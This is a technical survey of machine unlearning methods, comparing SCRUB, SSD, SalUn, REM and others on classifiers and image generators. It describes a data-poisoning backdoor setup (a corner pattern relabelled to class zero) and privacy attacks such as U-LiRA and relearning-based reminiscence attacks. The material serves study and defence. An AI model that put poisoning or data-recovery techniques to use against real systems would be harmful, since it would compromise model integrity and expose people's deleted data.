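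A test on text shows how poor separation can harm a particular group of people. The team trained RoBERTa, a language model, to detect toxic sentences, but labelled every toxic sentence about LGBTQ people as normal. Those sentences were the forget set, and the related examples were harmless sentences about the same group. SalUn cut the share of forget sentences classified as normal from 85.06% to 13.66%, but accuracy on the harmless sentences fell from 97.77% to 60.80%, so the model flagged about four in ten of them as toxic. SCRUB and SSD kept that accuracy near 92% but corrected far fewer of the toxic sentences, leaving 56.15% and 67.78% of them, respectively, classified as normal.

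On one graphics card, SSD took 2.5 minutes, SalUn 6.1, SCRUB 9.4, Cheng and colleagues' method 14.2 and retraining 70.1. At equal batch sizes, fine-tuning used 2,949 MB of graphics memory, SCRUB 3,715 MB and SalUn 4,993 MB; SSD's memory use wasn't reported. SCRUB must hold both the teacher and the student in memory. SalUn used about 2 GB more than fine-tuning, which its mask can't explain, because one number for every weight of a ResNet-18 takes up only about 45 MB. The cause is probably elsewhere in the program.

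This case violates the assumption that the weights important to the forget set can be separated from those important to the retain set. The retain set was complete and included the other fish, but they made up too small a part of the retain loss to protect the features they share with the forget set.

### Three deletion requests in a row

In *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, Park, Shin and Woo (2026) applied each method three times in a row. They removed three classes at a time from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, and three people at a time from a ResNet-50 that identifies 100 people in VGGFace2, a set of face photographs. Each removal started from the model produced by the previous one, and the earlier forget sets were no longer available. They tuned each method on the first removal and kept those settings for the later ones.

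Two kinds of failure can appear over repeated deletion requests. Knowledge erosion is a fall in accuracy on retained data from one request to the next. Forgetting reversal is a rise in accuracy on data that an earlier request had removed. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, on what the model should keep after each request. For the second and third requests, it also gives accuracy on what earlier requests removed.

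| Method | CIFAR-100: retained | CIFAR-100: removed earlier | VGGFace2: retained | VGGFace2: removed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 76.6 → 76.7 → 77.2 | 0 → 0 | 96.7 → 96.8 → 96.7 | 0 → 0 |
| SCRUB | 77.2 → 77.8 → 78.0 | 2.0 → 1.2 | 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.4 | 2.4 → 4.1 |
| SSD | 68.5 → 53.8 → 37.9 | 6.2 → 3.4 | 85.5 → 23.2 → 2.0 | 0 → 0 |
| SalUn | 72.0 → 71.9 → 71.6 | 16.1 → 16.8 | 94.1 → 93.1 → 92.8 | 37.8 → 17.7 |

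Repeated deletions with SSD severely damaged the models. After three requests, the face model recognised only 2% of the people it should have kept, compared with about 1% for random guessing, so its perfect score on the removed people doesn't show selective forgetting. SSD has no repair step, so each round of shrinking parameters added to the damage from the last. Results varied widely with the classes removed, with a standard deviation of about 30 points after the third request on CIFAR-100.

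With SalUn, by contrast, retained accuracy barely moved, but the first three people became recognisable again. Accuracy on them rose from 0.67% after their own deletion to 37.8% after the next one. By then their photographs were in neither the forget set nor the retain set, so nothing in the training data kept the model from recognising them. The random labels may also have helped the model recognise them again. If the program draws wrong labels from all classes, some new forget images receive the names of people removed earlier, which trains the model to use those names again. Fan and colleagues' test of five successive deletions may have missed such reversals.

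SCRUB avoided both failures in these two tests, possibly because of its stay-close term. If the second request uses the model from the first request as its teacher, that teacher already gives the removed classes almost no probability on retained images, and the student copies this.

SCRUB did less well on the third data set, MUFAC, where a vision transformer estimated age groups from face photographs and each request removed 20 people. The reference still classified 72–74% of the removed photographs correctly. SCRUB was close after the first request, at 76.5%, but its accuracy on the removed photographs was 99.6% after the second and 100% after the third. It had stopped forgetting, so the settings from the first request did not work for the later ones. The two measures of failure cannot detect this, because a model that never forgot the photographs has nothing to relearn and loses nothing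 else.

A reversal can also bring a model closer to the reference. SalUn over-forgot the first 20 people in MUFAC, and its forget accuracy was 21.3%. After the third request, its accuracy on all the people removed earlier was 52.3%, compared with 66.8% for the reference. SSD's retained accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout, with a standard deviation of 42 points across three runs, which suggests that the first request ruined one model and left the other two usable.

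SalUn assumes that the forget set is complete, which failed here because the newest request covers only part of what the model must not recognise. SSD again struggled because it assumes that the weights for forgotten and retained classes can be separated. Small overlaps between them that might be tolerable in one edit caused ruinous damage after three.

### Poison that nobody has found

Someone who discovers corrupted training data has usually found only some of it. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for repairing a model in this situation. The retrained reference has a different role here, because the undiscovered examples are still in the retain set and a model retrained on that set learns the same fault.

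In their poisoning test, the team put a small white pattern in the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 training images, or 1% of the data, and relabelled them all as class zero. A model trained on this data learns a backdoor that makes it assign any picture with the pattern to class zero. The team then gave each method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images to unlearn and measured how well the edited model classified unseen pictures with the pattern.

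Retraining had no effect on the backdoor when fewer than 80% of the poisoned images were known. SCRUB did somewhat better than fine-tuning, but both performed poorly because they train on the contaminated retain set. SSD removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified (50 images), but retained accuracy fell by an average of 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. Schoepf and colleagues report in *Potion* that SSD's accuracy in these tests sometimes dropped by as much as 20 points, even after extensive tuning, and they consider the method too unreliable for removing poison in practice.

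The calculation for the fish explains why 50 images can be enough. Suppose that a weight only detects the white pattern. All 500 poisoned images use it, so its ratio is 1 divided by 1%, or 100. The 450 undiscovered images lower the ratio from 1,000 but leave it far above the threshold, so SSD shrinks the weight. SSD removes a feature from every image that has it, which harmed the other fish but helps the owner of a poisoned model.

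SSD failed on swapped labels. Goel and colleagues exchanged the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and did the same with maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. SSD did not reduce the confusion at any discovery rate, and it lowered accuracy on the other classes by 1.6 and 5.4 points. The team suspected that a backdoor depends on a few weights while confusion between two classes involves many. As evidence, they reported importance ratios of around 800 for the poison but none above 200 for the swapped labels. Some of this difference may be due to the size of the forget set, which limits how high the ratio can go, because the CIFAR-10 test had ten times as many swapped labels as poisoned images.

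SCRUB did worse than fine-tuning on the swapped labels and lost 3.3 points of retained accuracy on CIFAR-10. This limits how far an owner can rely on Kurmanji and colleagues' best result, because their forget set contained every wrong label. SCRUB did succeed on PCam, a collection of tissue scans labeled as showing cancer or not, even when little of the poison was known. PCam has only two labels, so moving the model away from the wrong one moves it toward the right one.

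*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) added a second factor, how much the corrupted examples have in common, to the existing one, the share of corrupted data discovered. Images with random wrong labels share nothing, images from swapped classes share more, and poisoned images all carry the same pattern. Training on a few poisoned images left in the retain set restores the whole backdoor, whereas a few randomly mislabelled images affect little beyond themselves.

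The team corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in each of these three ways and tested ten discovery rates for each. The table shows averages over all 30 combinations for a ResNet-9. "Corrected" is the share of corrupted images that the model assigned to their true class. The last column averages the product of the two accuracies.

| Method | Corrected (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
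| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 |
| Retraining without the known examples | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 |
| SCRUB | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 |
| *Potion* | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |

SCRUB kept test accuracy high but left most corrupted images misclassified. Gradient ascent, the crudest method in most comparisons, did better because it never trains on the contaminated retain set. *Potion*, which Schoepf and colleagues tested in place of SSD, removed the backdoor well but ruined the model when the corrupted images had little in common, which is why its average test accuracy is so low.

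REM lets the retain set bring the corruption back but controls which neurons learn it. It first adds new neurons to the network and removes the known corruption from the old ones without using the retain set. It then trains on all the data, sending every known corrupted example through the same group of new neurons so that this group learns the corruption. Finally, it deletes the new neurons. *Delta-Influence* (2024) instead enlarges the forget set by tracing a model's bad behaviour back to the responsible training images, starting from as little as one misclassified test example.

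Two assumptions failed in these experiments. The forget set was incomplete, so the retain set no longer represented what the model should keep.

### When an edit can stay local

Whether an edit disturbs other data also depends on the network's size. Alon and Dar tested SCRUB and SalUn on networks of different widths. They call a network underparameterised if it misclassifies more than 10% of its training images, and overparameterised if it misclassifies fewer than 0.1%, which means it has memorised nearly all of them.

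To see where unlearning changes a model's predictions, researchers took 300 planes through the space of possible images, each passing through three training images, one of them from the forget set. They compared the predicted class before and after unlearning at 2,500 points on each plane. When the goal is to remove a bias, predictions should change near the forget images and stay the same elsewhere. Wide networks usually came closer to this pattern than narrow ones, and their error on the forget set could rise further without much loss of test accuracy. Narrow networks sometimes seemed to do well on privacy, but mainly because they had memorised little before unlearning.

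This test measures closeness by pixel values. Two photographs of fish can differ in almost every pixel, so a change that is local in this sense could still harm related images. Cheng and colleagues' ResNet-18 had fitted its training data almost perfectly, and the damage to the other fish images was large.

In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) mathematically analyse an update like that of NegGrad+, with weight 1 − α on the retain loss and α on the forget loss. They assume that training has brought every example's gradient to zero, so only the curvature of the losses matters near the trained weights. Their measure of coherence is high if the losses of different examples curve in the same directions.

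A simplified example without random batches shows why this matters. Take α = 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.01, and suppose that both losses have a curvature of 1 in the same direction. Each step multiplies a small displacement of the weights by

1 − 0.01 · (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.996.

After 500 steps, 13% of the displacement is left, so the model has nearly returned to its original state and forgotten almost nothing. Now suppose the forget loss curves along a direction where the retain loss is flat. Each step multiplies the displacement by 1 + 0.01 · 0.3 = 1.003, so after 500 steps it is about 4.5 times as large. The forget loss rises, while the retain loss stays the same.

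Chang and Khanna prove conditions for both outcomes when the batches are random. They also show that, in a small two-layer network, coherence is lower when the network has memorised noise than when it has learned a signal common to many examples. Random details of different images point in nearly perpendicular directions, so memorised examples should be easier to forget.

They tested this on a ResNet-18 by adding noise of increasing strength to CIFAR-10 images before training, which forces the network to memorise more. After 450 unlearning steps, the average forget loss was 2.50 with the weakest noise, 2.93 with medium noise and 5.58 with the strongest. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 2.3, so only the strongest noise gave a clearly higher loss. The results support the claim that memorised examples are easier to forget, but the test recorded only the loss on the forget set, so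 it doesn't establish that forgetting them does less harm.

These results seem to conflict with *Potion*'s failure on randomly mislabelled images, which a network can only memorise. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that such examples are stored across many weights. Both can be true, because perpendicular directions can involve the same weights. In a network with two weights, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but moving along either one changes both weights. Training can follow one direction without moving along the other, but a method that shrinks or freezes individual weights cannot separate the two, however well it chooses the weights.

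## Privacy attacks and internal probes: whether the information is gone

A model may keep its accuracy because the edit was precise or because it removed very little. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) give examples of the second case in *The Unseen Threat*. They tuned a ResNet-18 on 200 images from each of five CIFAR-10 classes, then removed one class using either SCRUB or SSD. With both methods, accuracy on the retained data stayed above 98%, and test accuracy matched or exceeded that of the retrained reference model. But both edited models still recognised about 93% of the images in the removed class. On the full CIFAR-10, SSD kept retained accuracy at 100%, but the model still recognised 35% of the removed aeroplanes, even though the membership attack in that test labelled all the removed aeroplanes as unseen.

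Forget accuracy is enough to detect failures like these, but it misses cases where a model classifies the forget set about as well as the reference and still retains traces of the deleted data in its confidence, its predictions on similar images or its internal features.

### Two distributions for one image

Most published membership scores come from attacks that apply one rule to all images. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) introduced U-LiRA, a per-example attack, which builds a separate rule for each image. U-LiRA adapts an earlier attack on ordinary models.

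The tester trains many models on random parts of the data. Some of them train on the image in question and then unlearn it, while others never see it. For each model, the tester converts the probability p of the correct label into a score z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1. The tester then fits a normal curve to the scores of each group. For a new model with score z, the likelihood ratio is

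Λ = N(z; μ_u, σ_u²) / N(z; μ_n, σ_n²),

where N is the height of the normal curve, u stands for the models that unlearned the image and n for those that never saw it. If Λ is above 1, the attack guesses that the model unlearned the image. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the probability that this guess is right is Λ / (1 + Λ).

In an invented example, image A has an average score of 3 after unlearning (a probability of 0.95) and 1 if the model never saw it (0.73), with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A new model gives the correct label a probability of 0.92, so its score z is 2.44. The likelihood ratio Λ is then about 2.4, and the probability that the model unlearned the image is about 71%. Over many models, this rule would be right 84% of the time.

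A second image, B, might have the averages reversed, with a score of 1 after unlearning and 3 if the model never saw it. Unlearning has then removed too little of A's influence and too much of B's. An attack that applies a single rule to both images pools their scores, which are distributed identically for unlearned and unseen data, half centred on 1 and half on 3. The attack therefore does no better than guessing, although both images are highly vulnerable to an attack that treats them separately.

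The average accuracy of a per-example attack can also hide exposed individuals. If the attack is right half the time on 95 images and every time on the other five, its average accuracy is 52.5%, which looks close to guessing.

### How far weaker attacks overstated protection

A study by Hayes and colleagues, who included two of SCRUB's four developers, changed how researchers judged the privacy of unlearning. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then applied each unlearning method to every model with 40 different forget sets of 200 dog pictures, producing 10,240 unlearned models per method. They tested SCRUB, NegGrad+, ℓ1-sparse unlearning, gradient ascent, fine-tuning and two methods that change only the last layers, but not SSD or SalUn.

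Before unlearning, both U-LiRA and the basic attack from the SCRUB paper identified the images with more than 78% accuracy. After SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse unlearning, the basic attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which would suggest that little information remained. But Hayes and colleagues found that U-LiRA's advantage over guessing, which is 50% accurate, was two to three times as large. If the basic attack scored 54%, for example, U-LiRA would score 58% to 62%.

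The basic attack had an advantage because it learned its rule from labelled outputs of the model under attack, whereas U-LiRA had to rely on other models. The team also discarded runs that missed a method's own success criteria, so the leakage came from models that an owner would have accepted. For SCRUB, the criteria were high accuracy on retained data and an accuracy on forgotten images close to that on similar unseen images.

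Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so a weak attack may be good enough to compare methods but not to tell a user that the deletion worked. SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning performed best under both attacks and reduced the exposure of most forget images. But every method made some images easier to identify than before unlearning.

Chance also plays a large part in whether an attack succeeds, so a user's photograph may be exposed in one run but not in another. Hayes and colleagues examined one image in 100 models that had unlearned it with SCRUB and differed only in the order of the training batches. U-LiRA gave an average probability above 90% that the image had been in the training data, but it was wrong on ten of the models.

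Choosing a better stopping point for each example is hard. In a test on a language model, the team unlearned 100 random strings and stopped training on each one once its loss reached the average for models that had never seen it. But the losses of many strings kept rising because unlearning the others still affected them. U-LiRA's accuracy was over 75% at the end.

U-LiRA can underestimate leakage because it fits normal curves to scores that may not follow them after unlearning. For one CIFAR-10 image, the attack was right 50.1% of the time with normal curves and 55.6% with a more flexible fit. It also requires hundreds of models and detailed knowledge of the training procedure, which few outsiders have, so its results are better read as an auditor's estimate of how much a model leaks than as a forecast of what a typical attacker would learn.

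This matters for privacy deletions, but much less for an owner who wants to correct wrong labels, because the edit can succeed even if everyone knows which labels were wrong.

### Retained images can become easier to identify

Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on dog pictures in the retain set before and after unlearning. More than half of the pictures became easier to identify as training data after SCRUB or ℓ1-sparse unlearning, and nearly 70% did after NegGrad+.

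Accuracy on the retain set doesn't reflect this collateral damage. If further training raises a model's confidence in the correct label of a retained image from 0.95 to 0.999, its answer is correct both times, but the score z rises from 2.9 to 6.9, farther from the scores of models that never saw the image. Hayes and colleagues suspect that training on the retain set causes this by encouraging the model to memorise those images. They suggest using differential privacy during this training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model.

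If this explanation is right, the repair steps that protect SCRUB's accuracy also make its retained data easier to identify. SalUn could have the same problem because it trains on the retain set throughout the edit. SSD does no training, so it avoids this cause, but the study tested neither SalUn nor SSD.

Some of the added exposure may be an unavoidable effect of deletion. Earlier research on ordinary training found that making some examples more private can expose others. Hayes and colleagues compared the retained images' exposure after unlearning with their exposure before it, not with their exposure in a retrained reference, so their figures don't separate the effect of the method from that of having less data. The percentages also count the images that became more exposed without measuring the size of the increase, and they cover only the class the deleted images came from.

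In another test, U-LiRA classified images as retained, forgotten or never seen. Adding the retained category did not make the attack less accurate, because retained images were easy to recognise. Most errors were mix-ups between forgotten and unseen images. After SCRUB, the scores of the one retained image plotted were even more distinct from those of the other two groups than before.

### Slightly altered copies of deleted images

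An edited model can agree with the reference on a deleted photograph and still disagree on slightly altered copies of it. In January 2026, Hsu and colleagues proposed measuring this "residual knowledge" with the ratio

r = (share of altered copies the edited model classifies correctly) / (the same share for the retrained reference).

If the edited model recognises 90 of 100 noisy copies and the reference recognises 75, r is 1.2. A value above 1 suggests that the edited model retains more information about the image than it should. The team averaged r over the whole forget set.

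In the main test, they removed 2,000 aeroplane images, half of that class, from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and made 100 noisy copies of each image. SCRUB's forget error was 12.45%, close to the reference's 9.47%. The ratio for the team's own method stayed near 1 with very weak noise and fell below 1 as the noise increased, and SCRUB's ratio followed roughly the same course.

SSD's ratio was below 1 even without noise, because its forget error was 66.45%. SSD therefore left no residual knowledge by the team's definition, but it severely over-forgot. It also caused collateral damage, with test accuracy of 88.59%, compared with 93.30% for the reference.

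SCRUB did worse on the small set of five classes, where the team removed 100 images of one class. Its ratio stayed above 1 under the strongest type of alteration. Its forget error was only 1.33%, compared with 8.33% for the reference, so ordinary forget accuracy already showed the problem. The reference is doubtful here too, because the training details say that every model in this test started from a network trained on all of CIFAR-10, so the reference had probably seen the forget images.

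On ImageNet-100, a larger set of photographs, Hsu and colleagues concluded that SSD had not fully suppressed knowledge of the forget set. Yet the edited model misclassified about 90% of the forget images, compared with about 13% for the reference. The two results are compatible only if a few images with very large ratios dominate the average, which can happen when the reference rarely recognises an image.

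The study also lacks a control for chance. r is exactly 1 for the retrained reference because the study compares that model with itself. Two models retrained separately would disagree on some altered images even though neither was trained on the originals, so a ratio slightly above 1 may be ordinary variation. Comparing several retrained models with one another would show how large a ratio indicates a trace.

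Individual images can again differ from the average, but the team reports figures on this only for other methods. After fine-tuning with noise added to the updates, none of the CIFAR-10 forget images had a ratio above 1 in their original form, but 8.5% did when the team altered them slightly.

The ratio suits privacy deletions, where the goal is to match the retrained reference. If the goal is to prevent a behaviour, the share of altered copies that the model still recognises matters more. Hsu and colleagues describe a customer who opts out of paying by face or palm scan, but whom the system might still accept after a small change to the image. If the retrained reference also accepted most of the altered scans, the system would be unsafe even with a ratio of exactly 1.

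### Features that separate a class the model never saw

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) examined the internal features of models that had unlearned whole classes. They trained a linear probe on each model's features, using labelled images from all classes, including the forgotten ones, and tested it on unseen images. They used ResNet-18 for the CIFAR data sets and the larger ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet. They tested SCRUB and SalUn, among other methods, but not SSD. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent.

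| Model | CIFAR-10: 1 class | CIFAR-10: 3 classes | CIFAR-100: 1 class | CIFAR-100: 10 classes | Tiny ImageNet: 1 class | Tiny ImageNet: 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.02 | 94.00 | 75.00 | 75.90 | 60.80 | 66.08 |
| Retrained reference | 77.35 | 67.33 | 85.20 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 30.36 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 78.23 | 72.40 | 66.92 | 56.00 | 56.90 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 89.63 | 77.80 | 72.66 | 55.60 | 56.52 |
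| Random labelling | 92.49 | 90.25 | 79.00 | 72.08 | 58.00 | 57.82 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 73.91 | 67.20 | 62.32 | 58.00 | 54.68 |

The SCRUB and SalUn models appeared from their own answers to have forgotten almost everything, with forget accuracy between 0% and 5.5% in all six settings. However, the probe still recognised most of the supposedly forgotten images. Gao and colleagues call this an illusion of unlearning.

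But a probe also recognised 77.35% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class in the retrained reference, which never saw that class. The probe used features the model had learned from the other classes. Only probe accuracy above the reference's level can therefore count as a trace of the forget set.

By that standard, SCRUB left no excess when it removed a single class of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. SalUn exceeded the reference by 15 points on CIFAR-10 but was 7 points below it on CIFAR-100. The excess was clearer when 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet were removed at once, with both methods about 26 points above the reference. A network trained without any of those 20 classes is less likely to learn features that distinguish them, whereas the edited models started with such features.

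The CIFAR-100 column is puzzling because the reference did better on the missing class than the original model did on a class it had trained on. One possible explanation is that a network packs the training images of familiar classes into tight groups, so a probe could learn to assign anything outside those groups to the unfamiliar class. The probe's slightly lower accuracy on the retained classes is consistent with this, since some of their unseen images would also fall outside the groups. The figure is also an average over only five classes.

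SalUn and random labelling gave nearly the same probe results in every setting, consistent with the matched mask ablation. SalUn and SCRUB differed more sharply when Gao and colleagues assigned each CIFAR-10 image to the class with the nearest average features. This recovered 93.70% of the forgotten class after SalUn and 55.30% after SCRUB, compared with 47.06% for the reference.

They attribute the mismatch between features and answers to the final layer. In a well-trained network, images of the same class have similar features, and the final-layer weights for that class respond strongly to them. After unlearning, the forgotten images still had similar features, but the class's weights no longer matched those features. To find out how much an owner could achieve with this change alone, they applied the unlearning methods to the final layer only.

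| Method and layers changed | CIFAR-10: retained classes | CIFAR-10: forgotten class | CIFAR-100: retained classes | CIFAR-100: forgotten class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB, all layers | 91.37 | 0.00 | 73.67 | 0.20 |
| SCRUB, final layer only | 93.12 | 0.00 | 74.01 | 5.00 |
| SalUn, all layers | 93.19 | 0.00 | 72.96 | 0.00 |
| SalUn, final layer only | 93.38 | 0.00 | 73.93 | 1.00 |

The figures are accuracies on unseen images. The final-layer edits left the features unchanged, but they caused less collateral damage in all four comparisons and forgot almost as well. A ranking based only on these accuracies would therefore favour these shallower edits.

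As a remedy, Gao and colleagues tie the final layer to the average features of each class, so that the model can't forget by changing that layer alone. With this restriction, SCRUB's probe accuracy on the CIFAR-10 class fell from 74.79% to 60.68%, but the model itself recognised 33.78% of the class. With SalUn, the model recognised 78.07%, which can hardly count as unlearning. The team treats probe accuracy below the reference's as an improvement. That may be reasonable when the aim is to prevent a behaviour, but when the aim is privacy, it is another departure from the reference.

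How much these features matter depends on who can use them. Users who see only the model's answers will find that it no longer names the class. But anyone who can download the weights can train a new final layer, and even a model that perfectly matches the reference might still have good enough features to rebuild the ability. Separable features help when the goal is to correct swapped labels, since a model that has confused cats with dogs needs features that tell them apart.

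### Traces that further training brings out

A forgotten class can also leave a trace in how quickly the model relearns it. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*, compared this speed with how quickly the model learns classes it has never seen. The comparison controls for features that any trained network would have. On the retrained reference model, the attack does no better than chance, because all of these classes are equally new to that model.

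In each trial, the team kept five classes out of training and had the model unlearn a sixth. They used a vision transformer for CIFAR-20 and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100. They also tested removing a random tenth of the data. In that test, a short period of further training exposes forgotten images if the model becomes unusually accurate on them compared with unseen ones. The table gives the attack's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50%.

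| Method | CIFAR-20: one class | CIFAR-100: one class | CIFAR-10: random tenth | CIFAR-20: random tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 50.00 | 50.00 | 50.30 | 51.35 |
| SCRUB | 68.75 | 61.57 | 51.60 | 63.30 |
| SalUn | 95.27 | 81.33 | 53.40 | 55.40 |
| Random labelling | 95.52 | 82.47 | 52.20 | 57.10 |
| ℓ1-sparse | 63.34 | 62.67 | 51.20 | 57.60 |
| Fine-tuning | 86.99 | 86.32 | 50.40 | 57.00 |

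SalUn's result on the CIFAR-20 class is the clearest evidence that a model can keep its accuracy while much of the information remains. Its retained accuracy was 99.96% and its test accuracy within 0.3 points of the reference's, but the attack identified the removed class almost every time. Xiao and colleagues suggest that methods based on random labels mainly change weights near the output, which agrees with SalUn's high probe and grouping results on CIFAR-10.

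Attacks that used only the model's outputs would have missed some of the remaining information. Against SCRUB on the CIFAR-20 class, two of them scored 50.42% and 50.00%, while the attack with further training reached 68.75%. On the CIFAR-100 class, however, one output-based attack reached 64.44% against SCRUB, slightly more than the attack with further training.

The class results may come from fewer cases than the reported 50 trials. Nearly all the detection rates in the paper are multiples of 6.25%, as they would be with 16 unlearned classes. If so, the small difference between SCRUB and ℓ1-sparse unlearning could easily be chance, but the 27-point gap between SalUn and SCRUB on CIFAR-20 is too large to dismiss.

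For random forget sets, SalUn leaked less than SCRUB on CIFAR-20 and slightly more on CIFAR-10. SCRUB's retained accuracy on CIFAR-20 fell to 76.58%, yet the attack still reached 63.30%, so heavy collateral damage does not show that the deleted data are gone. Leakage was generally higher on CIFAR-20 than on CIFAR-10, probably because the models had memorised more. The reference's retained accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 31 points on CIFAR-20 and by 11 on CIFAR-10.

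Xiao and colleagues also propose a defence that first pushes the forget set's internal features away from their original values without using the retain set, then repairs the model in a separate phase. This brought the attack down to 52.28% on the CIFAR-20 class, with a retained accuracy of 99.97%. When they combined forgetting and repair in a single phase, the attack reached 95.52%. SalUn also trains on both sets at once, while SCRUB alternates between them, so the timing of the repair might explain part of the difference between the two methods.

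The study did not include SSD, but Hsu and colleagues tested it in a similar way after removing half the aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. They counted how many epochs of further training each model needed to bring its loss on the forget set back to about the original level. The retrained reference took 17 epochs on average and the SSD model took 7, which suggests that SSD had left some information about the forget set in the model despite its very high forget error. The SCRUB model had not reached that level after 30 epochs.

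An attacker needs the weights, or a good copy of the model, to use further training in this way. Without either, the attack on individual images is no stronger than an ordinary output-based one, so the main concern for a company that keeps its weights private is what the outputs reveal. If a company publishes its weights, fast relearning is a privacy risk if each class is a person, and it also makes an unwanted ability easier to restore.

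## Image generators and language models: whether the restrictions carry over

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, so a tester can count how many of its choices unlearning has changed. Image generators and language models produce open-ended output, and their owners often want to remove a subject, a style or a body of facts rather than specific training examples. The original SalUn paper includes tests on image generators. In language models, keeping outputs close to the original model's and updating only selected weights are usually used separately, each with some other forgetting loss.

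### From wrong labels to mismatched prompts

A diffusion model creates an image by starting with pure noise and removing the noise it predicts, step by step. During training, the program adds random noise ε to an image to produce a noisy version x_t, where t marks the amount of noise. The model predicts ε from x_t and a text prompt c. Its loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t | c)‖², where ε_θ is the prediction.

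The output has no class label to randomise, so Fan and colleagues tie the forgotten prompt to content that doesn't match it. SalUn minimises

(average of ‖ε_θ(x_t | c′) − ε_θ(x_t | c)‖² over the forget set) + β · (average diffusion loss on the retain set),

where c is the prompt to forget, such as "airplane", and c′ is another prompt, such as "car". This β sets the strength of the protective term and is unrelated to the β in soft SalUn. The forgetting term is zero when both prompts lead to the same prediction, so a request for an airplane should then produce something else. The mask works as it does for classifiers, but it uses the gradient of the diffusion loss on the forget images. By default it again freezes half the weights.

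Fan and colleagues do not discuss two properties that follow from the formula. If each denoising step draws from a normal distribution with a fixed spread σ, the KL divergence between the steps for the two prompts is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². The forgetting term is therefore a KL divergence up to a scaling factor. Because SalUn minimises this term, it has a natural stopping point, whereas SCRUB's forgetting term can grow without limit.

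The formula also doesn't determine which prompt's prediction should change. Both predictions depend on the weights being trained, so unless the program holds one prediction fixed, the model could lower the loss by treating "car" like "airplane". The retain loss counteracts this by training the model on pictures of cars with the prompt "car".

### Measuring image quality with FID

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. A pretrained classifier converts each image into a list of features, and the tester calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features in each collection. Then

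FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2)),

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated ones have 6 and 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

FID doesn't measure whether a picture matches its prompt. A generator that swapped its outputs for "church" and "golf ball" could keep the same FID over the pooled images. FID also depends on the reference images and the sample size, so its values are comparable only within one experiment.

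### Imagenette and the random mask

Fan and colleagues made Stable Diffusion forget the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, one at a time. They compared SalUn with Forget-Me-Not and Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which trains the model to steer away from the forgotten prompt. They measured forgetting as the percentage of images generated from the forgotten prompt that a separate classifier did not assign to that class, and used FID to measure image quality on the other classes.

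| Method | Forgetting (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 99.82 | 1.22 |
| ESD | 99.40 | 1.49 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 42.54 | 1.30 |

SalUn's lead over ESD is small. The forgetting scores for each class are all multiples of 0.2%, which suggests 500 images per class. If so, SalUn failed on 9 of 5,000 images and ESD on 30. SalUn had the lower FID for six classes and ESD for four. For tench, a fish, SalUn's FID was about twice ESD's (2.53 compared with 1.22).

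Imagenette has no retrained reference, but the team did retrain a smaller diffusion model on CIFAR-10 without one class. This took 80,000 updates, compared with 1,000 for SalUn. SalUn came close to the reference in image quality, with an FID of 11.21 against 11.69, while ESD's was 17.37. All three models forgot the class in at least 99% of images.

Fan and colleagues also replaced SalUn's mask with a random one on CIFAR-10. Some requests for airplanes then produced noise, and the images of several other classes got worse. They conclude that a proper mask is important for image generation. Their evidence is a set of sample images for one forgotten class, with no FID or forgetting score for the random mask. These samples are too few to show how often such failures happen or whether another random mask would cause them too. The matched ablation on classifiers showed no comparable advantage for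 SalUn's mask, and the image-generation test is too small to establish that generators behave differently.

When the team varied the mask's size, freezing 90% of the weights left the class in the model, while freezing 10% removed the class but lowered image quality. The number of free weights therefore matters, but the test doesn't establish which ones should be free.

### Removing a style, an object or a combination

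*UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark from a team that overlaps with SalUn's, tests damage more directly. It trains Stable Diffusion further on pictures labelled with both an object and a painting style, removes individual styles and objects, and uses a classifier to check what the model then draws. In the table, "same kind" means the other styles after removing a style, or the other objects after removing an object. All figures are percentages.

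| Removed | Method | Forgetting | Accuracy: same kind | Accuracy: other kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | SalUn | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 |
| Style | ESD | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 |
| Object | SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 |
| Object | ESD | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 |

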